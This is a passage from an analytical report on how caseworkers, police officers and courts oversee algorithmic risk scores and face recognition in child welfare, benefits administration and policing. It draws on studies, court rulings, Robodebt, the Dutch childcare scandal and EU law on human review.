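The evidence is strongest for scores that were too low. When the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff investigated high-risk reports about as often as they did when the mandatory label appeared. The investigators' findings also supported these decisions. Among reports scored 11 to 15 that staff screened in, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

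Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label, only nine percentage points below the rate for all labelled reports. Some of these reports probably deserved investigation anyway, since their correct scores may have been just under the threshold. Nobody can tell how many unnecessary visits the label caused without knowing what staff would have done without it.

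A worker can also override a wrong score without noticing that it is wrong. A worker who hears that a toddler is alone in a flat will send someone regardless of the score. The child gets the same protection, but the unnoticed fault stays in the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that staff might have found the fault if the screen had shown the facts behind each score. They also saw a risk that staff might have trusted this summary and stopped opening the original records.

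Those records were probably a large part of why staff did so well. They still contained the correct family history, and staff had time to read them and had learned to do so before the scores were introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who joined later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, gives some reason for concern. Less experienced workers made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. This fits Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of supervisors, but it does not show that the newcomers decided worse. The senior workers were far more likely to order an investigation at any given score, and some of those investigations may have been unnecessary.

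### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of officials discussing the scores at work, which can show what they thought of the scores in a way that records of decisions cannot. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a new risk score and others to work without it. It filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports.

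The model used 460 pieces of information to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The chance of removal was below 5% for children with scores under 9, and 35% for those with a score of 20. Teams read and discussed the family's history and the new report, and reached a view before opening the score. They spent about 12 minutes on each report.

Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team's view. Caseworkers remarked on it and moved on. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but found middling ones useless. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the share of children at each score who later left home. A team could have used this to set a cut-off, but the teams discussed only the score.

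When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for reasons why it was wrong. They thought the model gave too much weight to old events or to particular risks such as alcohol, and had no information about the family's present circumstances. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.

A high score changed a decision only twice. In one case, a team that had screened out an allegation of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some unexplained cuts. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open report on the child. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that report and proposed combining the two.

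Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. For a score ten points higher, their figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 60% in the odds of investigation to a rise of about 80%. The transcripts are better evidence that the scores seldom changed anyone's mind.

The study does not show that the caseworkers were good at finding errors. They sensibly pointed out that a score based on past records could not reflect an injury in the new report. But they also expected the score to rise if a parent had a criminal record, which this model did not use. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials. The study also had no independent measure of which decisions were right, so it cannot show whether the children would have been safer if the teams had followed the score more often.

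The teams knew researchers would study the recordings, which may have made them more careful. The tool was also new, so the study could easily have missed any complacency that develops with use. And because the teams had formed a view before they opened the score, these results may not apply to an office where officials see the score first.

### Where scores did change decisions

The recordings came from a larger randomised trial in the county. Eiermann and colleagues report that, in that trial, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports.

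The effect was clearer in Northampton County, where supervisors received the score alongside the usual case records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial that randomised access to the score across 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

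Another field experiment, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), found that gaps in harm between children of different races, sexes and income levels were about half as large when workers had access to an algorithm. Access also reduced the disproportionate investigation of Black children with low risk scores.

These trials are good evidence that a score can help officials on average. They are much weaker evidence on whether officials catch its mistakes, because a team that followed every score might also improve the average. The fall in later reports in Northampton County should also be interpreted with care, because a child in foster care is away from the parents, and there may be fewer reports about the child even if the placement was unnecessary.

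The way an agency tells staff to use a score also matters. Feely, a researcher quoted in UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, found that agencies had to work out for themselves how to combine a risk assessment with professional judgement. In what the study called the "tight state", some workers manipulated the assessment. Workers also escalated cases involving families they probably would not have considered at risk themselves. Agreement between officials and the tool means little in such an office, because some workers have changed the tool's result to match their view and others have acted against their own.

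Snow's interviews with front-line officials, in *From satisficing to artificing*, suggest that they most often combine a tool with their own judgement, less often ignore it, and rarely defer to it. But people may not know that they defer, or may not want to admit it. The airline pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared would probably also have told an interviewer that they had used their judgement.

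### Selective deference in Dutch experiments

Deference can also depend on whom the advice concerns. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment on teachers' contracts, the 904 participants relied more on low scores when the teacher had a Moroccan name. This effect was about as strong whether the score came from an algorithm or a human expert, so prejudice explains it better than any special trust in computers.

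The 1,345 civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again suggest that the childcare benefits scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants answering a survey soon after a national scandal may also have taken care to appear unbiased. The experiments therefore support selective deference among other participants, but do not establish whether officials defer selectively when handling real cases.

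### Four ways a review can fail

In the child welfare studies, officials had other evidence and some freedom to disagree. Other agencies have given their staff neither, and a bad decision there can look like inattention when the official lacked the evidence to spot the error or the authority to correct it. The invented claim by the warehouse worker, whose March wages looked too high because her employer had paid arrears, can illustrate how these causes differ from inattention.

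| Failure | What happens to the claim | Would more careful checking help? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The wage record shows the arrears, but the caseworker does not open it | Yes |
| Information | The caseworker reads everything on the screen, but it shows only a risk score | Only if the caseworker can get the wage record |
| Authority | The caseworker spots the arrears, but the manager forbids changing the result | No |
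| Law | The agency's rule counts arrears as ordinary monthly wages, though the law does not allow this, or the law itself requires this harsh result | No, someone has to change the rule or the law |

Real cases often combine several of these. Three well-documented failures of automated benefits administration, in Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa, resulted much more from problems with information, authority and law than from lapses in attention.

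### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had long checked the income that people on benefits reported against tax records. When the figures differed, an officer looked into the case and might ask an employer for payslips before deciding whether the person owed anything. The scheme later known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed most of the officers' work. The agency's computer found the differences, and the person on benefits had to explain them. If they did not reply or could not find their old payslips, the computer spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and used the average to calculate a debt.

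Suppose a labourer earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The labourer's average income over the whole year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the computer, using this average, will calculate that the agency overpaid the labourer by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights. The total is a debt of A$5,850, although the labourer owes nothing.

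An officer with the payslips could have seen the mistake within minutes, but the agency had increased these checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and officers no longer examined most of them. The agency had shifted the checking to people who often had no records from several years earlier and did not know how the computer had calculated the figure.

Some people inside the system noticed the problem, but senior officials did not act on the feedback they received. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had warned senior managers in 2017 that the agency was claiming debts people did not owe. Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. From 2017 some tribunal members ruled against debts based on averages, but the department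 neither appealed nor stopped using the method.

The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

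Restoring an officer's review of every file would have caught many of the false debts, but only if the officer could reject the average and ask for payslips. An officer told to accept the average when no payslips arrived would have approved the labourer's debt, however carefully they read the file.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to estimate the risk that an application for childcare benefit was incorrect, and staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff received no information about why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority had found in 2020 that the model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, and that this was discriminatory.

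Staff who did not know the reasons for a score could check an applicant's documents but could not judge whether the applicant had been selected for a good reason. Suppose the authority receives 1,000 applications from Dutch citizens and 1,000 from foreigners, and 10% of each group contain a mistake. If staff check 100 of the first group and 200 of the second, they will find about 10 mistakes among the Dutch citizens and 20 among the foreigners. Someone who counts only the mistakes might conclude that foreigners are twice as likely to make one, although the rates are the same. Even if every check were accurate, staff would have no way to see the discrimination.

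For years the tax authority also reclaimed a whole year's benefit when parents made a small error. A family that received €12,000 but failed to show that it had paid the last €300 of its own share of the childcare costs could have to repay all €12,000. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate.

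A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had made the law and the courts that had upheld its harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had advised it to compensate a group of parents whom it had treated unlawfully, but, as in Australia, the internal warning had achieved little.

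Better explanations would have given staff a chance to object to the use of nationality, but would not have let them reduce a repayment demand that managers and judges thought the law required. The model also did not select all of the families. Palmen's advice concerned about 300 families who lost their benefits after investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud. People made that decision, so the model cannot be blamed for the whole scandal.

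### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for adults with little or no income. It was worth R370 a month when the High Court in Pretoria ruled on it in January 2025, and people with more than R624 a month did not qualify. Applicants had to apply online. The social security agency then compared their details automatically with government databases and looked for money coming into their bank accounts.

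Money in an account is a poor measure of income. If a woman with no job receives R700 from her sister to pay for a funeral, the bank record is accurate and the computer has read it correctly, but she is no better off. Somebody has to know what the money was for to see this.

Applicants should have been able to explain their case on appeal, but the regulations prevented them from submitting new evidence, so even a careful reviewer had to decide on much the same information as the computer. In a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, the High Court ruled that the online-only applications, the automated checks, the broad definition of income and the limits on appeals were unlawful.

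The government applied for leave to appeal. Under South African law, this normally suspends the court's order, so the judgment did not immediately give applicants a better review. The ruling is still useful because it describes what went wrong. The agency gave applicants an appeal to a human decision-maker, but its rules excluded the evidence that could have shown the computer's result was wrong.

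### Universal Credit in late 2026

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. It also runs Targeted Case Reviews, which Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes as checks that people are getting the correct amount. A review can find overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud. In November 2026 the DWP was testing an AI model that identifies claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department said staff would make all the decisions.

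A month earlier, the government had told Parliament in a written answer that the DWP did not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because a review is not a fraud investigation and a member of staff decides what to do after it. But a review can uncover suspected fraud, so a model that chooses whom to review can still affect who is investigated.

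Automated data matching already helped to identify cases, according to CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, which also says the DWP expected to find something wrong in about 30% of reviewed claims. At that rate, staff have to review 1,000 claims to find 300 incorrect ones, and 700 people with correct claims go through a review. If a better model raised the rate to 40%, staff would find the same 300 by reviewing 750 claims, and only 450 people with correct claims would be reviewed. This would benefit both claimants and the department.

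The arrangement also avoids the worst feature of Robodebt if staff look at the evidence before they change a payment. Like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, they could then correct a bad selection without knowing why the model made it. They may find this harder if they assume that a claim the model picked must have something wrong with it, a form of automation bias. Pressure to save money could have a similar effect. The DWP has committed to saving £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, and a caseworker whose manager counts only overpayments has little reason to look for underpayments.

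Even careful checks of individual claims cannot correct an unfair choice of whom to check. The DWP has faced this concern since 2021, when it introduced a model to detect false claims for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments for new claimants. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reports that the model was still in use and still controversial. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, looked into concerns that using machine learning on these claims might discriminate against certain nationalities. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that it sought assurances from the department and took no further action, which does not prove that the model treats nationalities equally.

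To test for discrimination, the DWP would need to compare selections and results across groups, including claims the model did not select. The government's October answer gave no referral or outcome rates by protected characteristic, which in British law includes race, sex and disability, although the question had asked for them. A caseworker cannot work out these rates from their own files, however carefully they review each one.

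## Police officers, face recognition and risk scores

An officer who gets a live face-recognition alert may have only seconds to check it. A detective with a still from a shop's security camera can take days over a list of similar faces, and an officer recording a report of domestic violence gets a risk score while the victim is still there to answer questions. Findings about one of these jobs may not hold for the others, because the officers have different amounts of time and different evidence to check the computer's output against.

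### From alert to identity check

London's Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six deployments and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. An alert required a similarity score of at least 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a passer-by and someone on the force's watchlist. Officers in a control room, often a van, then compared the two pictures. If they found the match credible, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked documents or fingerprints.

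| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Alerts that officers could act on | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

Eight of the system's 42 matches were correct, or 19%, and newspapers reported that it was wrong four times in five. Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the force attacked the findings. The headline figure counts 20 matches as wrong although nobody checked those people's identities. Officers checked the other 22 people, and the match was wrong for 14 of them, or 64%.

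If all 16 rejected matches were false, the officers caught 16 of the 30 false alerts, not counting the four people who got away. This was useful, but the officers didn't reject any alerts until midway through the third deployment. They accepted the first seven, six of which were wrong, then rejected 16 of the remaining 35. At an early briefing, an officer had told colleagues that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

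The officers therefore seem to have started with too much trust and lost some of it, whereas the control problem predicts that trust will grow with use. One likely reason is that identity checks gave them feedback within minutes, which most caseworkers don't get. But Fussey and Murray warn that watchlists, locations and equipment also changed between deployments.

Many of the rejected matches were also easy to reject. Two paired a man with a woman, one paired people of different ethnicities, and others showed an obvious gap in age. The pairs that fooled officers presumably looked more alike, so officers may have caught well under half of the plausible lookalikes.

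### Stops that did not wait for the review

The officers in the van were supposed to be a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, but a stop could go ahead without their approval. Sometimes they radioed a description while they were still discussing the match, to avoid losing the person. Every time they did this, colleagues tried to make a stop, even when the officers in the van eventually decided against it. When the officers in the van disagreed, the practice became to intervene, which Fussey and Murray call a "presumption to intervene".

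At the last two deployments, street officers also carried phones that received each alert at the same time as the van. The phones also showed possible matches with scores below 0.55. Street officers never turned down a stop that staff in the van had approved, but on at least five occasions at the final deployment, they made the decisive choice to stop someone. Two of those five people were on the watchlist.

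One of the two correct stops came after officers in the van had rejected the match, so the more deliberate judgement was not always the better one. Something similar happened in Soho, where two officers were looking at the same screen. One ruled out the match because of the age difference, but the other had already left the van and stopped the person, who was the day's only confirmed match. Some laws require two people to confirm a biometric match, but the second opinion can prevent a wrong stop only if officers wait for it.

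Even perfectly accurate face recognition would not have prevented every unnecessary stop. In Romford, the software correctly recognised someone on the watchlist, but the list was out of date and the courts had already dealt with that person's case.

### One false alert in 17 deployments

The technology and the way the force uses it have since changed a great deal. South East Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The totals for two recent periods come from Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, from the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, and from summing the entries in the Metropolitan Police's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

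| Period | Deployments | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 203 | 2,077 | 10 | 962 |
| 6 January to 16 October 2026 | about 295 | about 2,880 | 17 | about 1,500 |

The force also publishes a much smaller error rate, 0.0003%, which it calculates by dividing the ten false alerts by the more than three million faces scanned. That figure measures how likely a passer-by is to set off a false alert. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which was about 0.5%.

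Part of the improvement comes from a higher threshold, now usually 0.64. Only three of the usable alerts in Soho and Romford scored that high, and all three were correct. The other five correct matches scored lower, so the higher threshold would have missed them. Scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable, but the example shows how a threshold can replace some of the filtering that officers used to do.

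What officers now add is much less clear. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for under five minutes, the BBC reports. If officers compared the pictures and rejected those four matches, they caught 40% of the false alerts, but some of the four may have walked away. The 2026 log has no column for rejected alerts. A match rejected without a stop would seem to belong in the column for false alerts that nobody confirmed, but that column shows zero for every deployment. Either officers hardly ever reject an alert on the pictures alone, or the force records those rejections differently.

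Accepting nearly every alert may be sensible at this error rate. If officers had wrongly rejected 1% of the 2,067 correct alerts in 2024–25, they would have let about 21 people on the watchlist go to spare at most ten others a stop. In that case, the most important review is the conversation on the street, where officers can get evidence that the computer does not have.

That review can fail too. In February 2024 a camera wrongly matched Shaun Thompson near London Bridge. According to South East Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. If so, the officers discounted good evidence against the match, a more stubborn error of commission than that of Skitka's students, who mostly failed to look. One case cannot show how common this is, but an officer who sees one false alert in 17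 deployments has few chances to learn from such mistakes.

### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were black. The force said that the imbalance was not statistically significant, given the small sample. Whether it was depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about 5.5% of the time. The probability falls to about 1.2% if the share was 40%, and to less than one in 10,000 if it was 20%. The make-up of the watchlist could also matter, since a false alert occurs when a passer-by resembles someone on it.

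Only the organisation can look for such a pattern, as with the selection of benefit claims. Essex Police, another English force, paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

### The police case

The Metropolitan Police argues that live facial recognition cameras find dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. Its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. Over 100 of those arrested were sex offenders. The force recorded 12 false alerts in 2025, none of which led to an arrest, and says trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. In the judicial review, the court found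 that the force's policy complied with human rights law and contained effective safeguards.

This is a strong case on accuracy, and officers did learn to reject bad matches during the trials. But a court ruling on a policy does not measure how carefully officers follow it. The benefits also vary from place to place. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned about 470,000 people in six months and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). On London's railways, police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which led to one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026).

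Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is consistent with the totals for 2024–25, when fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest. But most of these people were correctly identified. The watchlist also includes people such as sex offenders under court-imposed conditions, whom officers may want to check without arresting.

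### How a list of faces can mislead a witness

A detective submits a picture of an unknown person, and face recognition software returns the most similar faces in a database, ranked by score. It usually returns somebody, whether or not the offender is in the database. An analyst picks a candidate, and the detective may then show a witness that person's photograph alongside photographs of several other people.

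The software selects a candidate for looking like the offender, which makes a witness more likely to pick that person out even if they are innocent. Suppose witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 80% of the time. They might pick out an innocent suspect 10% of the time if the police suspected that person for an unrelated reason, such as a car seen nearby, but 60% of the time if the software chose the person for the resemblance. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, the witness's choice makes guilt 89% likely in the first case (0.8 ÷ 0.9) and only 57% likely in the second (0.8 ÷ 1.4). The detective may think the witness has confirmed the software's match, when the witness and the software have mostly responded to the same resemblance.

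Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 followed this path. A search with a blurry image of a watch thief returned Williams's old driving-licence photograph as the ninth candidate. An analyst judged it the best match, and a detective put it in a photo line-up. A security contractor who had only watched the video acted as the witness and chose it. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he had nothing to do with. Human judgement contributed to the error, because the analyst chose Williams over eight faces that the software had ranked higher.

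In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her out of a line-up after a face search produced an old photograph of her. A *Washington Post* investigation, *Arrested by AI* (2025), counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches. It found that police could probably have cleared most of these people with basic work such as checking alibis. The detectives had the time and authority to check but did not, so automation bias is a more plausible explanation for their mistakes than for those of a rushed officer on the street. But investigators also fix on the wrong suspect without computers, and eight known cases cannot show how often face searches mislead them.

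Many police forces have a rule that a face recognition match is only a lead and cannot justify an arrest by itself. Police can satisfy that rule with a line-up that adds little evidence. In New York in 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams after a face search and a witness's choice from a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, the city's police may not arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up, or even hold a line-up unless independent evidence links the candidate to the crime. The city also agreed to audit past cases in which a face search had contributed to an arrest warrant.

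### What an algorithm's answer does to face matching

Matching unfamiliar faces is hard even with time and a clear picture. David White and colleagues, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), gave people lists of candidates that software had selected from a database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Practice alone evidently did not teach the officers much, perhaps because nobody told them which of their decisions had been wrong.

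John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin studied how the computer's answer itself affects people's judgments in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a label, "same" or "different", and were told that either a computer or a person had made that decision earlier. Others saw no label. The labels moved the ratings a full step on the scale toward the labelled answer. Labels attributed to a computer had the same effect as those attributed to a person, even though volunteers trusted people more than computers to identify faces.

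Howard and colleagues then checked whether the labels made people worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, as you would expect if they stopped looking carefully, or changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same. Volunteers who saw labels distinguished the pairs as well as those who didn't, so the labels had changed how much resemblance they required.

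This is hard to reconcile with the theory that automation bias is mainly a failure of attention. It also suggests that telling people to look more carefully would achieve little, because the volunteers were already looking. An officer who sees an alert may examine both faces properly and still accept a weaker resemblance than usual. Lowering the standard is reasonable when the computer is nearly always right, but it makes the officer more likely to accept the rare false match. The volunteers were not police officers and had no person in front of them to question, so the size of the effect on the street is unknown.

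### Spain's domestic-violence scores

Spain has used a risk program called VioGén since 2007 to decide how much protection to give people, nearly all of them women, who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer interviews the woman and answers questions about threats, injuries, weapons and the man's behaviour. The program converts the answers into one of several risk levels, which determine the protective measures, from occasional phone calls to constant police protection. Officers can raise the level but cannot lower it.

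Officers seldom raise the risk level that VioGén assigns. The campaign group Eticas reported in its *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the program's level in about 95% of cases, and Spanish officials gave *The New York Times* the same figure in 2024. It is hard to tell how much of this agreement is deference. Some of it is compulsory, because officers cannot lower a level they think is too high. Officers also supply the answers that the program uses, so one who is worried about a woman could raise the level without an override by describing an ambiguous incident as severe.

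The *Times* also reported a review of 98 killings of women whom the program had assessed, 55 of whom it had placed at negligible or low risk. These deaths are terrible failures of protection, but the proportion placed at those levels is weak evidence of the program's accuracy. Suppose 9,000 women are at the lower levels, where one in 3,000 is killed, and 1,000 are at the higher levels, where one in 500 is. Three of the five deaths will be in the lower group, although the risk is six times as great in the higher one. To judge the officers, researchers would need to know whether those 55 women had told the officers something that should have prompted a higher level.

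The Eticas audit has its own limits, because the group worked from outside, using public data and interviews with women who had been through the process. The interviews also point to a different weakness. Women answered the questions soon after an assault, often frightened and confused, so the program could be working from wrong answers. An officer who notices this can slow down or ask again, which is probably the most valuable check anyone makes on the score.

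Later versions have changed the program more than the officer's role. A 2019 revision added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. VioGén 2, introduced in January 2025, removed the lowest level, "no appreciable risk", so a woman who reports violence can no longer be given that rating. This protects women whose rating an officer would have failed to raise. Police defend such a program on the grounds that they have to divide limited protection among tens of thousands of active cases, and that a common form ensures officers ask every woman about the same warning signs.

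### Lay people and pretrial scores

Experiments can compare people who see a risk score with people who don't, a comparison missing from the Spanish figures. Before surveying oversight policies, Green ran such experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 online workers read short profiles of American criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Those who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the program alone. They could not reliably tell how accurate their own predictions or the program's had been. The score also pushed their estimates up more for black defendants and down more for white ones.

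In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 lay participants make decisions as well as predictions. Some decided whether to release defendants, and others whether to grant government loans. Seeing a score made participants give risk more weight in deciding whom to release, and this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Unlike an autopilot, which does not change where the pilot wants to go, a risk score can apparently change how much someone cares about risk compared with, for example, a defendant's liberty. This effect is not among the classic operator problems.

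The experiments differ from police work in ways that probably matter. Judges usually make pretrial decisions, and the participants were neither judges nor officers. They had only a written profile with much the same facts the program used, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. A Spanish officer can ask a woman a question, watch her reaction and ask another. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people use a score when they have little other information than of how a trained officer uses one after an interview.

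### Losses that nobody has measured

Automation bias is the best supported of the operator's losses in police work, with evidence from the early London alerts, the American arrests and the experiments on faces. The evidence on complacency is more ambiguous. London officers accepted too many alerts when the system was poor, but only about one alert in 200 is now false, so a high rate of acceptance would no longer show that officers check too little.

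There seems to be no published test of whether officers judge alerts worse towards the end of a deployment, which often lasts five or six hours. The vigilance decrement might take an unusual form here, because the software scans the crowd and the officer only responds to alarms. A typical deployment produces around ten alerts, so the officer is unlikely to miss one. The greater danger may be that the officer compares faces hastily after several hours of correct matches. The force could test this by having officers judge pairs of known faces at the start and end of a shift.

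No one has shown that these tools cause skill decay in police officers. White's study of passport officers suggests that many people who compare faces for a living have little special skill to lose. Detectives do have skills they could lose, such as testing an alibi, but the known wrongful arrests show only that they failed to use them. In Spain, an officer who joined after 2007 may never have assessed a woman's risk without the program.

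## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people extra safeguards when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Those safeguards generally no longer apply once there is meaningful human involvement, which means that a person must weigh the decision and not merely sign it. A claimant's legal rights can therefore depend on whether a caseworker weighed the computer's recommendation or signed it unread, even if the decision is the same either way. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, points out that human review has two legal functions. It helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and an organisation may also have to provide it to comply with the law.

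### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of housing benefit would. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for the police.

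Under joint guidelines from EU data protection regulators, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone give a token sign-off. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. AP's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft from the Dutch data protection authority, also draws on the EU's AI Act, under which human oversight is meant to prevent or reduce harm. On that view, a reviewer who could not stop a wrong decision would not count, however long they spent on the file.

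In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a large credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

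The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency that cuts payments whenever a program's score is high, even if a caseworker signs each cut. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and a court might see less need for the rule when one agency calculates the score and uses it, since that agency has all the information.

It is also hard to tell when an official draws strongly on a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The child welfare teams in Douglas County, who changed only two decisions after seeing a score, would be at the other extreme. In cases between these extremes, the rate of agreement is weak evidence of reliance on the score, since careful reviewers also agree with a good program. A claimant would need evidence of what the caseworker would have decided without the score, and only the agency could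 easily collect it.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The AI Act addresses the psychology of oversight more directly. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many programs used for benefits and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

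Awareness of these errors offers modest protection, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after learning about them. The requirement for authority may matter more in an office where managers discourage overrides.

Article 14 also has a rule for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate, so it may not protect people in some of the places where it would matter most.

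The benefit of a second person depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each officer rejects 40% of false matches and wrongly rejects 1% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, a false match gets past both officers 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64%. They also wrongly reject about 2% of correct matches. But if both look at the same two pictures and the same score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case they catch no more false matches than one officer would.

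### Which EU duties apply now

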